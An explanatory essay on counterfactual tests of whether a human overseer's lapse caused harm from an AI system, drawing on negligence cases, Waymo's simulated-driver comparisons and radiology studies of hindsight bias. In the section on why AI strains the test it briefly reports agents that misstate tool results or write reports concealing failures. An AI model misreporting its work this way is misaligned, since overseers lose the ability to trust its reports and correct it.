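# Counterfactual tests for whether human oversight of AI could have prevented a harm

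## What the question is and when it arises

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, watches the system or reviews its output and has some power to correct or stop it. When the system does harm while the overseer is inattentive, absent or too trusting, the lapse is often what allowed the harm. In other cases the lapse may look like the cause, but the harm would have happened whoever was on duty, because no reviewer could have seen the error or because the stop button did not work. A counterfactual test distinguishes these cases by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the overseer had done what the role required.

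In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to write medication orders, and a pharmacist must approve each order before a nurse can give the drug. The system orders a dose suited to healthy kidneys for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The pharmacist approves the order without opening the patient's record. The drug builds up to a toxic level in the patient's blood and causes lasting harm.

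The hospital and the people are fictional, but such errors do occur. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, that found faults including a dangerously high drug dose. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Anyone who investigates such a report will eventually ask about the human who was supposed to catch the mistake.

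### Four questions that run together

Asking whether the pharmacist "was responsible" combines four questions: whether the pharmacist had a duty to check the order, whether the pharmacist breached it, whether the breach made any difference to the patient, and whether the pharmacist is to blame. Counterfactual tests address only the third question, and much confusion comes from expecting them to settle the others.

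Duties come from law, contracts and professional rules, and they remain unsettled where AI is involved. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (2026) notes that a British commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare reported in September 2026 that health professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override and stop high-risk systems, but it will not bind the first of those systems until December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). To decide whether a duty was breached, we compare conduct with a standard. If the hospital's rules required pharmacists to open the record before approving, there was clearly a breach in the invented case.

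Judges mix these questions up too. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury left an emergency department after 19 minutes because a receptionist had wrongly told him that he would wait up to four or five hours. He suffered permanent brain damage. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim mainly because it found that the hospital owed him no duty about waiting times, and it emphasised the pressure on such departments. The UK Supreme Court said that pressure of work is relevant to breach, meaning whether staff fell below a reasonable standard, and then considered duty, breach and causation separately. By the same reasoning, a queue of hundreds of orders might excuse a pharmacist for not opening a record, but it would not show that nobody had a duty to open it.

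Whether the pharmacist is to blame is a separate question. On the usual account, restated in *Don't blame me* (2026), people are morally responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. A finding that the lapse made no difference therefore counts against blaming the pharmacist for the injury, but approving the order without reading it was still careless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever set an AI system to work must answer for what it did, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

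### The but-for test

Lawyers usually decide whether a lapse made a difference with the but-for test, under which the lapse caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The textbook illustration in English law is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (decided in 1968, reported in 1969). At about eight in the morning on New Year's Day 1966, three night-watchmen came into a London casualty department. They had been vomiting since they drank some tea at about five. The casualty officer did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone that they should go home and contact their own doctors. The tea had contained arsenic, and one of the men, Mr Barnett, died about five hours later.

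Barnett's widow sued. Mr Justice Nield held that the hospital had breached its duty of care to Barnett but dismissed her claim. Wiss-Carline (2026) explains in the student case summary *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* that even if the hospital had admitted him, there was little or no chance of staff giving him the antidote in time. He would therefore have died of the same poison on the same day without the negligence.

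The test has the same form for the pharmacist, who also made a decision about a patient without looking. An investigator replaces the lapse with the conduct the role required and works out what would have followed. If the record held a blood test from that morning showing the kidney failure, a pharmacist who opened it would have cut the dose and spared the patient, so the lapse caused the harm. If the laboratory had not yet entered the result, the record would have looked normal, a careful pharmacist would have approved the same dose, and the patient would have come to the same harm. The pharmacist's actual conduct is identical in both cases, so even a complete film of it would not show whether the lapse mattered, and the investigator would have to find out whether the laboratory had entered the result in the record.

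The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg makes a related point in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024). He gives the example of a small child who drops things into the basket on a shopping trip. An observer can see that the child means to help, but to know whether the child did help, the observer has to imagine the trip without the child, which may well have been faster.

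In an English civil court, "would have" means "more likely than not would have", as the law firm Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) explains. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Interactive key cases* describes Barnett's death as inevitable, but his widow would have lost on much weaker evidence. This standard is odd when applied to events that never took place. Lord Nicholls, dissenting in the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), observed that a past event either happened or did not, whereas there is no such fact for a court to discover about a hypothetical event. Courts still generally treat the two alike and answer yes or no.

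In *Darnley*, the answer was yes. The UK Supreme Court relied on the trial judge's findings about each step of what would have happened without the receptionist's mistake. If the receptionist had told the man that a nurse would see him within 30 minutes, he would have stayed. He would then have collapsed inside the hospital, surgeons would have operated sooner, and he would have made a very near full recovery. If the evidence had contradicted any of those findings, the receptionist's mistake, like the casualty officer's, would have made no difference to the outcome.

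### Overseers who must approve and overseers who can only step in

How the but-for test applies to an overseer depends on what happens when the overseer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement on this basis. They call a person a "gate" (the familiar "human in the loop") if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and a "switch" ("human on the loop") if the process runs by itself but the person can prevent or change the output. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves just below one that acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the human does not respond, only the second computer acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this difference in kind as one of degree.

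The pharmacist in the invented case is an approving overseer. Without the approval, the patient would never have received the drug, but the same is true of every harmful order that an approving overseer lets pass, however carefully they reviewed it. Applying the but-for test to the approval therefore reveals nothing about oversight. The test must be applied to the lapse, which was approving *without opening the record*. The question is then whether a pharmacist who had opened the record would have refused or changed the order.

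If the software instead sends each order to the nurse after ten minutes unless the pharmacist blocks it, the pharmacist becomes a monitoring overseer. The order would have gone through in the same way with nobody on duty, so in that sense the pharmacist's inattention made no difference. Baum and Laux say that even when an overseer watches closely and decides not to intervene, the decision makes no causal difference to that particular output, although it does certify the output, and the overseer would have stopped a defective one. A monitoring overseer's failure to intervene can therefore matter only in comparison with an intervention that would have worked. If the "block" command only hid the order from the pharmacy's own screen, the pharmacist could not have helped the patient by using it.

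Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for people in the corrective position, and they would not use it for someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement. Everyday usage is looser, and the but-for test applies to that person as well.

An overseer's position can change within the same programme. In Utah, a pilot scheme allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system prescribes alone and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A physician who approves renewal number 100 without a proper review is an approving overseer, and the question is what a proper review would have found. If the later sampling happens after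 a prescription has gone to the pharmacy, a careless review of renewal number 400 comes too late to have harmed that patient. It may have harmed the next patient with the same problem, if a careful review would have led someone to fix the system in time.

### Why AI strains the test

With one order and one record, the test is not especially hard to run. Many AI systems work in ways that make it harder.

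One difficulty is that AI systems can act too fast for people to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking, which nobody can correct in time, so nobody in the car is really a monitoring overseer for that function, even if the manual gives them that role. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can create a milder version of this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face intermediate actions and outputs that arrive faster than they can meaningfully review them. If the harmful step was one of several hundred within a minute, even an attentive overseer could have missed it.

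Other errors are never shown to the overseer. An agent may combine several models that plan, execute and evaluate, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that interactions between these models can obscure critical information before a person sees any output. Agents also misstate what their software tools returned or write reports that conceal a failure, so a reviewer can read a report carefully and still believe that nothing went wrong.

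People also do not reliably catch some errors that are in plain view. A long generated text often has no single correct version to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Fatigue helps explain why lapses are so common, but it does not show whether a given lapse mattered. If anything, it should make an investigator more careful in judging that, because the large volumes of fast, opaque output that tire people are also where attention is likely to help least.

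Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. The stakes of any one reply may be low, and the damage may become clear only afterwards, when the replies are read together. An investigator applying the but-for test then struggles to say which message an attentive person would have stopped.

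A harm usually depends on more than one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of oversight in which some people correct single outputs, others watch how the system performs over time, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility, and that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices. Several safeguards can also fail together. If the pharmacist did not look and the command to reject an order was also broken, either failure alone would have let the dose through. The but-for test therefore identifies neither failure as a cause, a problem known as overdetermination.

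### The links that must all hold

For the pharmacist's lapse to have mattered, five things must be true:

1. The error was visible. Something that the pharmacist could have opened, such as the blood test, showed that the dose was wrong.
2. A pharmacist doing the job properly would have noticed it, which takes more than having it on the screen.
3. Having noticed, the pharmacist would have acted, and not trusted the system over the blood test or left the matter to the doctor.
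4. The action would have come in time, before the nurse gave the drug.
5. The control would have worked, so that rejecting the order really kept the dose from the patient.

Showing that the lapse made a difference requires all five links, so one broken link is enough to rule it out, and an investigator can start with whichever is easiest to check. In *Barnett* that link was time. A doctor who examined the watchman might have recognised the poisoning and sent for the antidote, but it would still have come too late.

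Researchers who study effective oversight list much the same ingredients. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions: power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The last two affect whether someone who has seen a problem will act on it. Neither list includes time as a separate item, though it is often the first thing to establish after an accident. Both lists also describe how well placed an overseer is in general, whereas the five links concern a single event. A pharmacist who is usually well placed to catch errors may still have had no chance of catching this one. Sterz and colleagues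 use the term "pseudo-options" for means of intervening that only seem to have an effect, such as stop buttons that do not work. A pharmacist with only a pseudo-option could have read the whole record, seen the failing kidneys and rejected the order at once, and the nurse would still have given the drug.

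## Choosing what to compare the lapse with

The but-for test requires us to imagine something else in place of the lapse, but the phrase "without the lapse" doesn't specify what. The pharmacist who approved the order without reading it might instead have opened the record, telephoned the doctor or been off sick that day.

Suppose the blood test showing the failing kidneys was on a second screen of the record, which most pharmacists at this hospital never open. A pharmacist who checked everything would have found it, but a typical one would not. The lapse therefore caused the harm if we compare it with a thorough check, but made no difference if we compare it with a typical one. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the cause if they use different comparisons, so an investigator has to specify what the overseer does instead, which earlier events stay the same, and which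 harm is at issue.

### What the overseer does instead

The reference overseer is the imagined person who replaces the real one. This could be an ideal overseer who never tires or looks away, a reasonably careful one, a typical one, or the actual person on an ordinary day. In the pharmacy, the ideal overseer opens every screen of every record. A reasonably careful one opens the second screen for this order because the drug leaves the body through the kidneys. A typical one stops at the first screen. The software's logs might show that the actual pharmacist rarely opens anything late in a shift.

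Researchers on driverless cars have worked out the ideal version in unusual detail. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, compares its software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes or swerves. In Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the simulated driver watches the road ahead throughout the conflict and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Its reaction time is measured from when events first depart from what it expected, and it responds faster to a sudden surprise than to one that builds slowly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, call NIEON an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

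Researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if either Waymo's system or NIEON had been responding to the other road user's dangerous move. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made five of its remaining six collisions less severe. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

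For questions about oversight, NIEON's six failures are more interesting than Waymo's lead. An investigator could replace a distracted safety driver with the same simulated driver, for example in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. If NIEON, which never looks away, would still have hit the pedestrian, the safety driver's distraction probably made no difference to whether the car hit her. We learn less if NIEON would have avoided her, because no real driver is that attentive all the time. Comparing people with an ideal overseer is therefore better for clearing them than for blaming them, though even then the result is not certain, since an unusually quick person might do better than the model.

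In 2026 Waymo introduced a reference model called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with the Dutch university TU Delft to represent a "careful and competent" driver. While NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, ReD also simulates how the driver revises beliefs about what other people will do and then chooses between braking, swerving or both. It can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. These additions bring the model closer to the reasonable care that courts ask about. Somebody still has to decide how much care is reasonable, however, and a company has an obvious interest in the standard for judging its own cars. Waymo has at least released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model.

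Comparing the lapse with what a typical overseer would have done sets a lower bar. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that when a system is compared with the average driver, the benchmark includes the worst drivers. The problem can be more serious in oversight. If nearly everyone in the pharmacy approves orders unread, a typical pharmacist would have approved this one too, and by this comparison nobody's lapse ever makes a difference. That result can help a hospital decide whether to retrain one person or redesign the job. But the comparison would be a perverse rule for assigning responsibility, because the worse a workplace's habits became, the safer everyone in it would be from blame.

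Comparing the lapse with the actual person's habits has the same drawback, but courts sometimes rely on habits. Oxford University Press describes a worker who fell to his death after his employer negligently failed to supply a safety harness. The claim failed because the worker had regularly refused to wear one, so he would probably have fallen anyway. When the habits are those of the person accused of the lapse, rather than the victim's, English courts ask a further question, which the House of Lords set out in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997).

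Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with croup. The barrister Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, recounts that on 17 January 1984 the ward sister twice spoke to the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, after episodes of serious trouble breathing. Dr Horn did not come. She had asked a junior doctor to go, but the junior's bleep had flat batteries. At about half past two Patrick's breathing and heart stopped. He suffered catastrophic brain damage and later died.

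The hospital accepted that Dr Horn should have come or sent someone. Both sides also generally accepted that intubation (putting a breathing tube into the windpipe) would have prevented the cardiac arrest. PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)* gives the two remaining questions as what Dr Horn would have done if she had attended and, if she would not have intubated, whether that would have been negligent. Dr Horn said she would not have intubated, and the trial judge believed her. On the second question, five experts said any competent doctor would have intubated, but three said it would not have been appropriate. Intubating a small child has its own dangers, and the judge could not dismiss the three experts' view as unreasonable, so the family lost.

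Under *Bolitho*, a claimant can succeed by showing either that the absent person would have taken the necessary action or that proper care required it. The second route stops people from using one failure to excuse another. Our pharmacist might truthfully say, "I would have seen the kidney result and approved the dose anyway," but that would be no defence if every competent pharmacist would have changed the dose. However, the split among the experts shows that reasonably careful overseers can differ in what they would do. If some of them would have let the harm happen, the claimant cannot win by the second route.

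Spencer thinks this can be unfair to the victim. Dr Horn's answer concerned a child she had not examined, and an examination might have revealed something that later events wiped out. He argues that the court should assume any such unknown finding would have favoured intubation, because the doctor's absence made it unknowable. He borrows the idea from an old case about a jeweller who refused to return a chimney sweep's jewel. The jury had to value the jewel as one of the best quality unless the jeweller produced it. The same argument could apply to a monitoring overseer who ignored a live display whose readings nobody stored.

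Asking what someone *would* have done makes sense only for some duties. In *Robbins v Bexley* (2013), a Court of Appeal judgment published by BAILII, a London council did nothing about its poplar trees between 1998 and 2006, and their roots damaged a house. Reducing their crowns by a quarter every few years would have been reasonable, but it would not have prevented the damage. The trial judge found, however, that if the council had pruned at all, it would have pruned much more severely, which would have prevented the damage. The Court of Appeal upheld the claim. The council had a duty to take some reasonable steps and had taken none, so the judge was right to ask which steps it would have taken.

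The court contrasted this with *Beary v Pall Mall Investments* (2005), in which a financial adviser failed to mention annuities. The client would not have bought one merely on hearing about it, but he argued that the adviser would have gone on to recommend one after raising the subject. The court refused to consider this, because the adviser's only breach was failing to mention annuities.

These cases suggest a procedure for investigating an overseer's lapse. The investigator first writes down what the role required. If it required a particular act, such as opening the laboratory results before approving an order, the comparison adds that act and leaves the overseer otherwise unchanged. The investigator then asks what the overseer would have done on seeing the results, and what they should have done. If the role was open-ended, such as "monitor the agent and step in when necessary", the investigator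 uses logs and past behaviour to work out what this overseer would have done if they had been paying attention. If the answer is "nothing", the investigator then asks whether doing nothing would have been acceptable. An overseer who vetoes everything would also have prevented the harm, but is not a useful comparison because hardly any role requires that.

### Which earlier events stay the same

After choosing the reference overseer, the investigator has to decide when the overseer takes over. NIEON takes over at the start of the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues explain that it starts with the results of everything the automated system did before then, so if the car was already going too fast for the street, NIEON is going too fast as well.

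This became a public argument after a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the US accident investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran out from between it and a large SUV to cross the road. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

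Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company presented this as evidence that its system improves safety.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, objects that avoiding crashes takes more than quick reactions. He notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have changed their driving before any child was visible, because drivers should expect children to run out from between cars at school drop-off. He says NIEON-style comparisons leave out whether the car should already have been more cautious.

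Rough arithmetic on Waymo's own figures shows how much the comparison depends on the human driver's approach speed. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount for every foot it travels. The attentive human in Waymo's comparison slows from 17 mph to 14 mph before the impact, which reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. If the same driver had kept to the 15-mph limit of the zone the car had just left, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, the car would have travelled less far while the driver reacted, leaving more room to brake. It would therefore have hit her at no more than the square root of 15² − 93, or about 11.5 mph. From an approach speed below about 9.6 mph, the square root of 93, the car would have stopped in time, so on these assumptions an ordinary human approaching at 9 mph would have done better than Waymo's system did approaching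 at 17 mph.

Whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly is a separate question that depends on what the driver could see. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator said it would examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

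Waymo's earlier research supports Koopman's general point. Waymo reported that in simulations of the Chandler crashes, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn. A comparison that starts at the conflict leaves out this kind of care, which appears to prevent many of the collisions.

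The comparison should start when the alleged lapse began. If the driver allegedly reacted too slowly, the history is held fixed up to the moment the girl appeared, and Waymo's comparison is the right one. If the driver allegedly approached a school too fast, the speed is part of the lapse and should not be held fixed. Waymo's figure of 14 mph may be accurate, but it cannot be used to answer the second allegation.

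The same choice arises in the pharmacy. Suppose the pharmacist had switched off the kidney-function alerts at the start of the shift because they kept interrupting. If the comparison starts when the order arrives, the alerts are already off and a careful pharmacist gets no warning. If switching them off was itself a breach, the comparison has to start at the beginning of the shift, with the alerts on.

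An investigator can also go back too far. Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have taken a different route. A car on another street would not have hit the girl, but neither would a car delayed ten seconds by a red light. An earlier choice should count only if care about this kind of danger would have changed it. Avoiding a school at drop-off time because children run into the road passes this test, but choosing another street to save fuel does not. The investigator should leave unchanged any events that did not depend on the overseer, such as the girl's run across the road or when the laboratory entered a result.

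### What counts as the harm

The Santa Monica collision also shows why the harm needs an exact description. On Waymo's account, an attentive human in place of the software would still have hit the girl, and would have hit her harder. Whether the human would have made a difference therefore depends on whether the harm is the collision or its force. Likewise, in the five collisions that NIEON made less severe, an inattentive safety driver would have caused the extra injuries but not the crash.

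The test is harder to apply when attention would only have delayed the harm. If the pharmacist had stopped the order but the system would have issued it again the next morning to a less careful colleague, the patient would have gained one day. A day makes no difference for some injuries, but for others it is long enough for someone to notice the kidney failure. Preventing a death only ever delays it, so "the patient died" is too broad a description for the test, and "the patient died that week of drug toxicity" is better. A description can also be too specific, since almost any change in the overseer's conduct would alter the exact minute of death. Reporting both the actual and the counterfactual outcome, with their timing and severity, is usually more informative than giving only a yes or no.

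There remains the question of how good an outcome the victim was entitled to expect. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build this into a formal definition. They give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and they add a default utility that represents the expected standard. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
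2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

In one of their examples, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than human readers overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree that a human would probably have caught the tumour and the patient would then probably have lived. The family compares the death with that survival. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. If death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the family sets the default at 1, and the patient suffered harm because the death falls below it. The hospital could set the default at 0, the outcome the policy produced for this patient, and then the death does not fall below it.

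Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. They point out that withholding a tip seems to harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Under their definition, each side can still pick the default that suits it, but must state its choice. If a hospital has promised that a radiologist will review every scan, its argument from policy is much weaker, because the policy included a human check. The default should then reflect what that check would normally have achieved for a patient with a visible tumour.

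The result also depends on which actions count as available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but the car is designed on the assumption that its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or having a worse crash. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that he could then have swerved around the obstacle. If his default is to be uninjured, the car harmed him whichever set of options is used. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse. The car strictly harmed Bob only if alerting him was an available action and he could in fact have avoided the obstacle.

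Beckers and colleagues also criticise a rival definition, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, that compares what someone did with a default *action*. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which they think is plainly wrong. But both kinds of default are useful to an investigator studying a lapse. The reference overseer is a default action, and the standard the patient could expect is a default outcome. If the pharmacist had opened every screen, found normal results and approved the order, the drug would still have harmed the patient, but the pharmacist would have done what the reference overseer would have done.

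## Finding out whether the error was visible to a person

A pharmacist who opens every screen and finds only normal results has not overlooked anything. An investigator therefore has to establish what a person in the overseer's position could have seen at the time. This is hard because the investigator already knows what went wrong and where to look.

### How an error can escape a careful person

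A person may have missed the error for one of three reasons. The system may not have shown the information that would reveal it, the information may have been there but taken skill or time to use, or the error may have been impossible for anyone to recognise even with all the information in view.

If the laboratory has not yet entered a kidney result, the system does not show it. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring also gets worse when signs of trouble arrive late or are scattered across several systems. Opening the record helps the pharmacist only if it shows that a result is missing. If it shows only last week's normal result, nothing warns the pharmacist, but if it shows "result pending", a careful pharmacist might hold the order until the result arrives.

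Suppose the record does contain the result, but only as a raw level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The pharmacist has to combine it with the patient's age and weight to see how poorly the kidneys are working. Closer attention could have prevented the harm in this case, so a lapse may well have mattered. But even an attentive person can fail at this kind of task in two ways. In mammography, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, a radiologist may not perceive a lesion, or may perceive it and wrongly decide it is not suspicious enough to act on.

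Other errors leave no sign that a person could act on. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 Swiss women who developed breast cancer within two years of a normal screening result. Three radiologists re-read the screening images, mixed with 90 normal ones, and discussed the doubtful cases together. In 82 of the 119 cases (68.9%), they found nothing that justified further tests. If an AI system had passed those 82 cases as clear and a radiologist had approved its reports without looking at the images, looking would probably have made no difference. But for about half of the 82, at least one of the three radiologists had initially given a score high enough to call for discussion, so the division between visible and invisible errors is not sharp.

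### Why looking back misleads

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Researchers have measured this bias unusually well in breast screening. Doctors diagnose some cancers, known as interval cancers, between two routine screenings, after the earlier one appeared normal. Other radiologists can re-read the old images to judge whether a colleague missed the cancer, and researchers can vary what these radiologists know.

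In a Norwegian study, *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists re-read the images of 231 interval cancers. Reading individually, they classified 46 of the cancers (19.9%) as missed when they did not know the outcome and 83 (35.9%) when they did. Under the strictest rule, which included only images that reviewers scored as probably malignant or worse, three cancers counted as missed.

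*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes an experiment that varied which other films reviewers saw alongside interval cancers. When 59 interval cancers were mixed with 416 other films, three reviewers classified 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers as missed. When the set contained only interval cancers, the figures were 27%, 27% and 25%. Even in the mixed set, two of the three reviewers made almost as many wrong selections as right ones, so some of their right selections may have been luck.

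Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, went further and did not tell the readers they were reviewing old cases. They changed the identifying details on the films of 21 interval cancers and mixed them into the daily work of three experienced radiologists, never more than one a day. Three of the cancers (14%) counted as missed under this method, compared with six (29%) in a standard review, where radiologists knew they were re-reading a special set. A difference of three cancers would prove little by itself, but it agrees with the larger studies. In all three studies, the better-informed readers classified roughly twice as many cancers as missed.

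Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* describes an experiment in which 34 radiologists looked at abnormal mammograms that gradually became clearer or noisier. Those who saw the clear versions first were more accurate and more confident when they reached the noisy ones. An investigator who opens the patient's record after the injury is in the same position as those radiologists. Knowing the answer seems to change what people see as well as what they decide, so trying to be fair, or being told to ignore the outcome, is unlikely to remove the bias. Juries have the same problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

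Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tested whether radiologists who knew nothing of a real lawsuit would see the findings at issue in it. Four expert witnesses for the patient had pointed out three findings on a CT scan that the original radiologist had not reported: fractures of two vertebrae, T3 and T10, and a one-millimetre widening of the joints at T10. Semelka and colleagues sent the scan, along with five others, to 31 radiologists. None of them found the T3 fracture or the widened joints, but 19 (61.3%) found the T10 fracture. The reviewers do not seem to have been careless, since HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* reports that 30 of the 31 found everything in another major trauma case. Semelka and colleagues take the result as a challenge to paid expert witnesses. But if the case had depended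 on the T10 fracture, the same result would have supported the patient, because most of the radiologists saw it. An investigator therefore has to ask whether people would have seen the particular sign that would have led someone to act, not how they would have read the scan as a whole.

### Blind re-review

Blind re-review means having other people repeat the overseer's task without knowing the outcome. For the pharmacist, it could work as follows:

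1. The investigator rebuilds exactly what the pharmacist had at the moment of approval: the AI system's order, every screen the pharmacist could open, and no result that the laboratory entered later. The AI system's answer must stay in, because people tend to accept a machine's output in place of their own checking (automation bias).
2. The investigator mixes the order among ordinary ones, most of them sound, without marking it in any way.
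3. Pharmacists with similar training work through the queue at a normal pace. They receive the same instructions as the original pharmacist and, since the comparison is with someone who opened the record, they open the record for every order.
4. The investigator counts how many stop or correct the faulty order, notes their reasons, and also counts how many sound orders they reject.

The instructions in the third step matter because people mostly find what they are looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. A re-review that asked people to look for "anything strange" would probably make the gorilla seem far more visible than it was to radiologists doing their usual work.

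The investigator also has to decide how much time to give reviewers. If the pharmacy normally allows ten seconds per order, testing reviewers at that pace shows what a typical pharmacist there would have caught. To find out what a reasonably careful pharmacist would have caught, the investigator has to allow as much time as reasonable care takes. Running the test at both speeds would show how much of the problem came from the workload.

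Suppose 20 pharmacists take part, and 12 of them stop the order because of the patient's kidneys. The estimated catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. With so few reviewers, chance could easily have moved the figure, so the investigator should report a range as well. One standard method is the Wilson interval, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, use for their own reader study. If p is the share who caught the error, n is the number of reviewers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

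- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the centre is 0.584 and the half-width is 0.197, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If investigators repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

The error was visible, since 12 of the 20 reviewers saw it. Whether most comparable pharmacists would have seen it is still uncertain, because the interval includes rates well below one half. With 100 reviewers and 60 catches, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. A count of zero is strong evidence that an error was hard to see, but it does not prove that nobody could have seen it. If none of the 20 had caught this error, the interval would still reach 16%. For the two findings that all 31 of Semelka's radiologists missed, it reaches 11%.

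The rate at which reviewers rejected sound orders shows how much of the 60% might be luck. If they rejected one sound order in ten, about two of the 20 reviewers might have stopped the faulty order without understanding what was wrong with it. The investigator therefore records their reasons.

### What the count misses

People who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual. The test also tends to contain errors more often than real work does, and people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

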